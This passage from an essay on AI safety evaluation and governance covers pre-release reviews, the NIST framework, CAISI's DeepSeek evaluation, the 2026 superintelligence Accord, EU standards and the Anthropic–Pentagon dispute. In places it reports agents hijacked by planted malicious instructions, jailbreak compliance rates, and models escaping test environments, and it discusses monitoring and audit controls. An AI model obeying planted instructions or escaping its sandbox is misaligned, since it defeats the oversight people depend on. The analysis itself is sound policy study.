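They might still disagree about how to run the test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is about 65%. An evaluator worried about criminals who will keep trying should allow ten or more attempts, while one interested in the model's reliability should report the result for a single attempt. Both figures are correct, and anyone can compare them if the evaluator publishes the number of attempts.

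Biology tests need more judgment because no responsible evaluator will ask a model to help make a real pathogen. Evaluators use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems, and then have to estimate how well a high score predicts real danger, which experts can disagree about even when they agree on the score.

A test score does not determine what a government should do about it. If a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, one government might ask the developer to delay the release. Another might give electricity companies early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems. A third might do nothing because it expects foreign models to be just as good soon.

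### Looking at models before their release

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their public release. Developers can decline, as Newsday (2026) reported. A May draft would have given officials up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The final version allows up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. It also gives the commerce secretary a role in the consultations, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

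PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) argues that the old and new policies have identical logic, since both give the government a view of powerful models before release. That fairly describes their purpose, but Biden's order legally required the developers it covered to report, whereas developers can legally refuse Trump's review.

The deadline also affects what officials can learn. If a full set of tests takes 45 days, evaluators who have only 30 must skip about a third of it or test less thoroughly. Even if nobody objected to any particular test, the industry's lobbying over the deadline was therefore partly a dispute about how thorough the testing could be.

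Outsiders could not check how officials used the time, because the framework for the reviews was confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Without the text, a rival company cannot tell whether officials apply the same tests to everyone, and the public does not know what result would cause concern.

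### The risk framework and "woke AI"

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to organise their safety work. Its 2023 edition groups the work under four functions. A company assigns responsibilities (govern), works out what could go wrong in its setting (map), tests for those problems (measure) and decides what to do about them (manage).

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, made 103 recommendations. One was that NIST revise its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion ...". The framework had, for example, advised companies to prioritize diversity and inclusion when deciding who works on AI risks.

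The instruction did not change the four functions. A company could still measure how often its chatbot spreads false rumours, but the government's guide would no longer prompt it to. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), advised companies that had relied on the framework for these subjects to supplement it if they still wanted protection. This is a small inconvenience for a large company, but a small company that only follows the official guide may never think of the missing subjects.

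Trump signed a related order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. It must also show "ideological neutrality", so it may not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally put partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

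The order defines neutrality in terms of intent. A vendor whose chatbot picked up a political leaning by accident, as Fulay and colleagues' reward models did, would arguably comply, while one that deliberately corrected the leaning might find it harder to show compliance.

The order's examples all come from the left. Its opening section objects to AI models that incorporate the concepts of critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. The order's general wording would also cover a model that slanted its answers to the right, but contractors trying to guess what officials will object to have only left-wing examples to guide them.

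In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies' spending, issued guidance on how to buy models under the order. It relies mostly on disclosure. Agencies should obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model and its limits, and a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases they can ask for more, such as details of training and the results of bias tests. The guidance does not set one political test that every model must pass.

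This restraint makes the policy easier to defend. Arnold & Porter also noted that the government would apparently not require guardrails against answers the administration disliked. Officials who wanted to impose conservative answers could have required a particular score on a list of questions, as China's standard does for socialist core values. A disclosure rule leaves vendors more freedom, but it also gives officials more discretion over whether to end a contract.

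### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Action Plan also called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In September 2025 the agency published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most of the evaluation covered things a buyer in any country might want to know. CAISI compared the models' cost and their skill at programming, hacking exercises and other tasks, and it tested their security. When evaluators used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An agent built on that model was on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that evaluators had planted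 in its task.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio alone is hard to interpret. It would be four if the American models repeated such narratives in 2% of answers and DeepSeek's in 8%, but also if the rates were 20% and 80%, which would be far more alarming.

The evaluation's choice of questions was one-sided, because it had no matching test for misleading claims by the American government. Its answer key may well be sound, since some official Chinese claims are false by any reasonable standard of evidence and a model that repeats them is less accurate. But if a Chinese agency collected 100 false statements by American officials and tested both countries' models on them, American models might do worse. Each agency could report its results honestly and still give its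 readers a lopsided picture.

Chinese researchers graded DeepSeek in a similar way against their own government's position on Ren'ai Reef, so the method was easy to adapt to a different political system. A fairer evaluation could include narratives from several governments and use graders who don't know which country's model wrote each answer.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is simply the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

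1. The company monitors what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The Accord has much in common with the promises that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* also included outside testing, but did not specify who would do the auditing (Fortune, 2023).

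| | Commitments under Biden, 2023 | Accord under Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Misuse, societal risks, and threats to national security such as biological and cyber risks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways |
| Outside check | Adversarial testing by outsiders | Assessment by an auditor or evaluator |
| Who may carry it out | Left open | Left open |
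| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Biology and cyberattacks appear in both columns. "Societal risks" has been removed, and unintended hacking was added after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models escaped test environments. The removal probably reflects politics, and the addition mostly reflects those incidents. Companies may still test for societal risks.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House announced no means of enforcing it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called this form of self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but warned that other questions remained open (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). One argument for self-regulation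 is that a company's own engineers know its systems best and can change a standard within weeks, while a legislature may need years.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. By the end of the month, each was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its board committee's first compliance meeting. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline applied to the audits themselves.

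Each company chooses its auditor and writes the minimum standards for its own controls. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but nobody outside the companies has to approve them. In the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed, a government would license the auditors and check their work.

The order of the deadlines creates another problem, because a company may hire its auditor a month before its standards are due and might naturally ask the auditor for advice on writing them. Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, warned in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. Desai wrote that the Accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

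Desai was also concerned about the scope of audits. Suppose a company's controls have ten serious faults, split evenly between monitoring during training and monitoring after release, and any competent auditor would find 80% of the faults in the areas it examined. An auditor that examined both kinds of monitoring would find eight faults. An auditor hired to examine only one kind would find four, and could honestly report finding no others. Customers who saw only the number of faults would think the company was safer if it had hired the second auditor.

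In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor warned that firms that do the work properly would lose business to firms that don't. Both auditors stand to benefit from stricter qualifications, which would help established firms like theirs. Their warnings are still sound, because a company under no legal pressure has reason to prefer a cheap and friendly auditor.

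The government has also changed which officials it puts in charge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that negotiated the deadlines. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An intelligence chief and a standards agency may draw different conclusions from the same incident report. The intelligence chief, for example, may conclude that a dangerous ability would be useful to have.

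### Fundamental rights in European standards

The European Union has tried to put both safety and rights into law. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems must identify dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable", a level for which the Act gives no figure.

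The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that fill in much of the law's detail. Committees of experts draft each standard, and national standards organisations vote on it. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a developer who follows it has met the duties it covers. Developers may prove compliance in another way, but few will, because doing so is more expensive and less certain.

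Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a screening program selects 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The women's selection rate is 80% of the men's. The program would pass if a committee set the minimum at 80% and fail if it set the minimum at 90%. Choosing the minimum requires a judgment about equality, even if the figure appears in a technical document.

Critics object that mostly the wrong people make such judgments. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that much of the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation. Large companies can pay employees to spend years on a committee, but charities and trade unions usually cannot. Engineers who know how to test a brake may have no training in discrimination law. Standards bodies also sell their documents, so people may have to pay to read rules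 that affect their rights. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse campaigners access to some toy safety standards, because such standards form part of EU law.

Defenders can point to several safeguards. Elected legislators wrote the basic duties and decided which practices to ban. The Commission asked the two bodies to involve fundamental rights experts, and it can refuse a standard that falls short. The Act also lets the Commission write binding "common specifications" if standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Courts can still hear a discrimination claim against a company that followed every standard, because the company is presumed to comply only with its duties under the Act.

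The defence is convincing about who makes the final decision, but less so about what usually happens. Commission officials can reject a standard, but they first have to notice a doubtful threshold in a long technical text. They also have to be willing to delay a standard that industry is waiting for, which leaves developers without guidance for longer.

Delays in writing standards have already affected the law. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that October they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, so that companies would not have to comply before the standards existed. A committee's timetable could therefore help determine when job applicants get legal protection,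 even though no one on the committee had voted against that protection.

The Commission deals more directly with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, governments and campaigners.

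Under the final code, published in July 2025, signatories with the most powerful models must always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first draft had also listed large-scale discrimination. The final version removed it from the compulsory list, though developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for further dangers. European drafters therefore moved in the same direction as the British and American governments, though less far and for partly different reasons.

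### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute over US military contracts became a fight over who writes the rules that an AI company's safeguards enforce. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put terms permitting "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

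Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Officials can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and a model could combine millions of records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

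Defense officials replied that they had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do, because elected leaders and courts answer to the public for military decisions, and because a commander could not plan an operation around software whose maker might object to it.

The government's argument is weak because, if officials never intended either use, accepting the exceptions would have restricted them little. The company's argument is weak because a company that can forbid two uses could later forbid more, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. The dispute was more about legitimacy than neutrality, since neither side claimed to be neutral about what the rules should be.

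The same technical safeguards could have enforced either side's rule. Suppose an analyst asks a model to combine purchased phone records and identify everyone who attended a protest. A monitor should block the request under Anthropic's rule but allow it under the department's if the search is legal. An engineer could switch between the rules by editing the monitor's policy, which supports the claim that enforcement can be separated from values. It also explains why both sides cared so much about who could edit the policy.

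On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said the contract also ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons independently, and that it would keep control of its safeguards.

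With the designation, officials used a security power as a bargaining tool. Congress had created such powers mainly to keep adversaries from using equipment the government buys for sabotage or spying, but officials applied the label to an American company after a disagreement about contract terms. As with uranium ore at the IAEA, a technical category had become worth fighting over because of its consequences.

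Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Neither interim decision settled whether a supplier may limit how the government uses its AI. In September Amodei joined Trump in signing the Accord, which covers how companies control their models but not which military uses they must allow.

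### Why some tests survived

Tests of hacking and biological abilities survived every change in these three jurisdictions. Biden's commitments, Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, the renamed British institute, the European code and Trump's Accord all include them. Other subjects were much less stable. The British institute dropped bias, the White House told NIST to remove the subject of misinformation from its guide, and an American agency began counting Chinese state narratives.

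The tests that lasted may have done so as much because governments agree about the danger as because the methods are neutral. No government wants strangers to have help making a nerve agent. Evaluators can count repeated Chinese narratives with much the same tools they use to count wrong medical answers. Bias tests still worked when they were dropped, but officials had changed their minds about which results they wanted.

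The consequences of a test changed even more, although the hacking exercises themselves could stay the same. In less than three years, American developers went from a duty to report, to no general federal duty, to a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days.

Three allied jurisdictions over a few years are a small sample, and their governments had similar fears about weapons. A government that wanted to build biological weapons might keep the same tests but use high scores to choose which model to buy.
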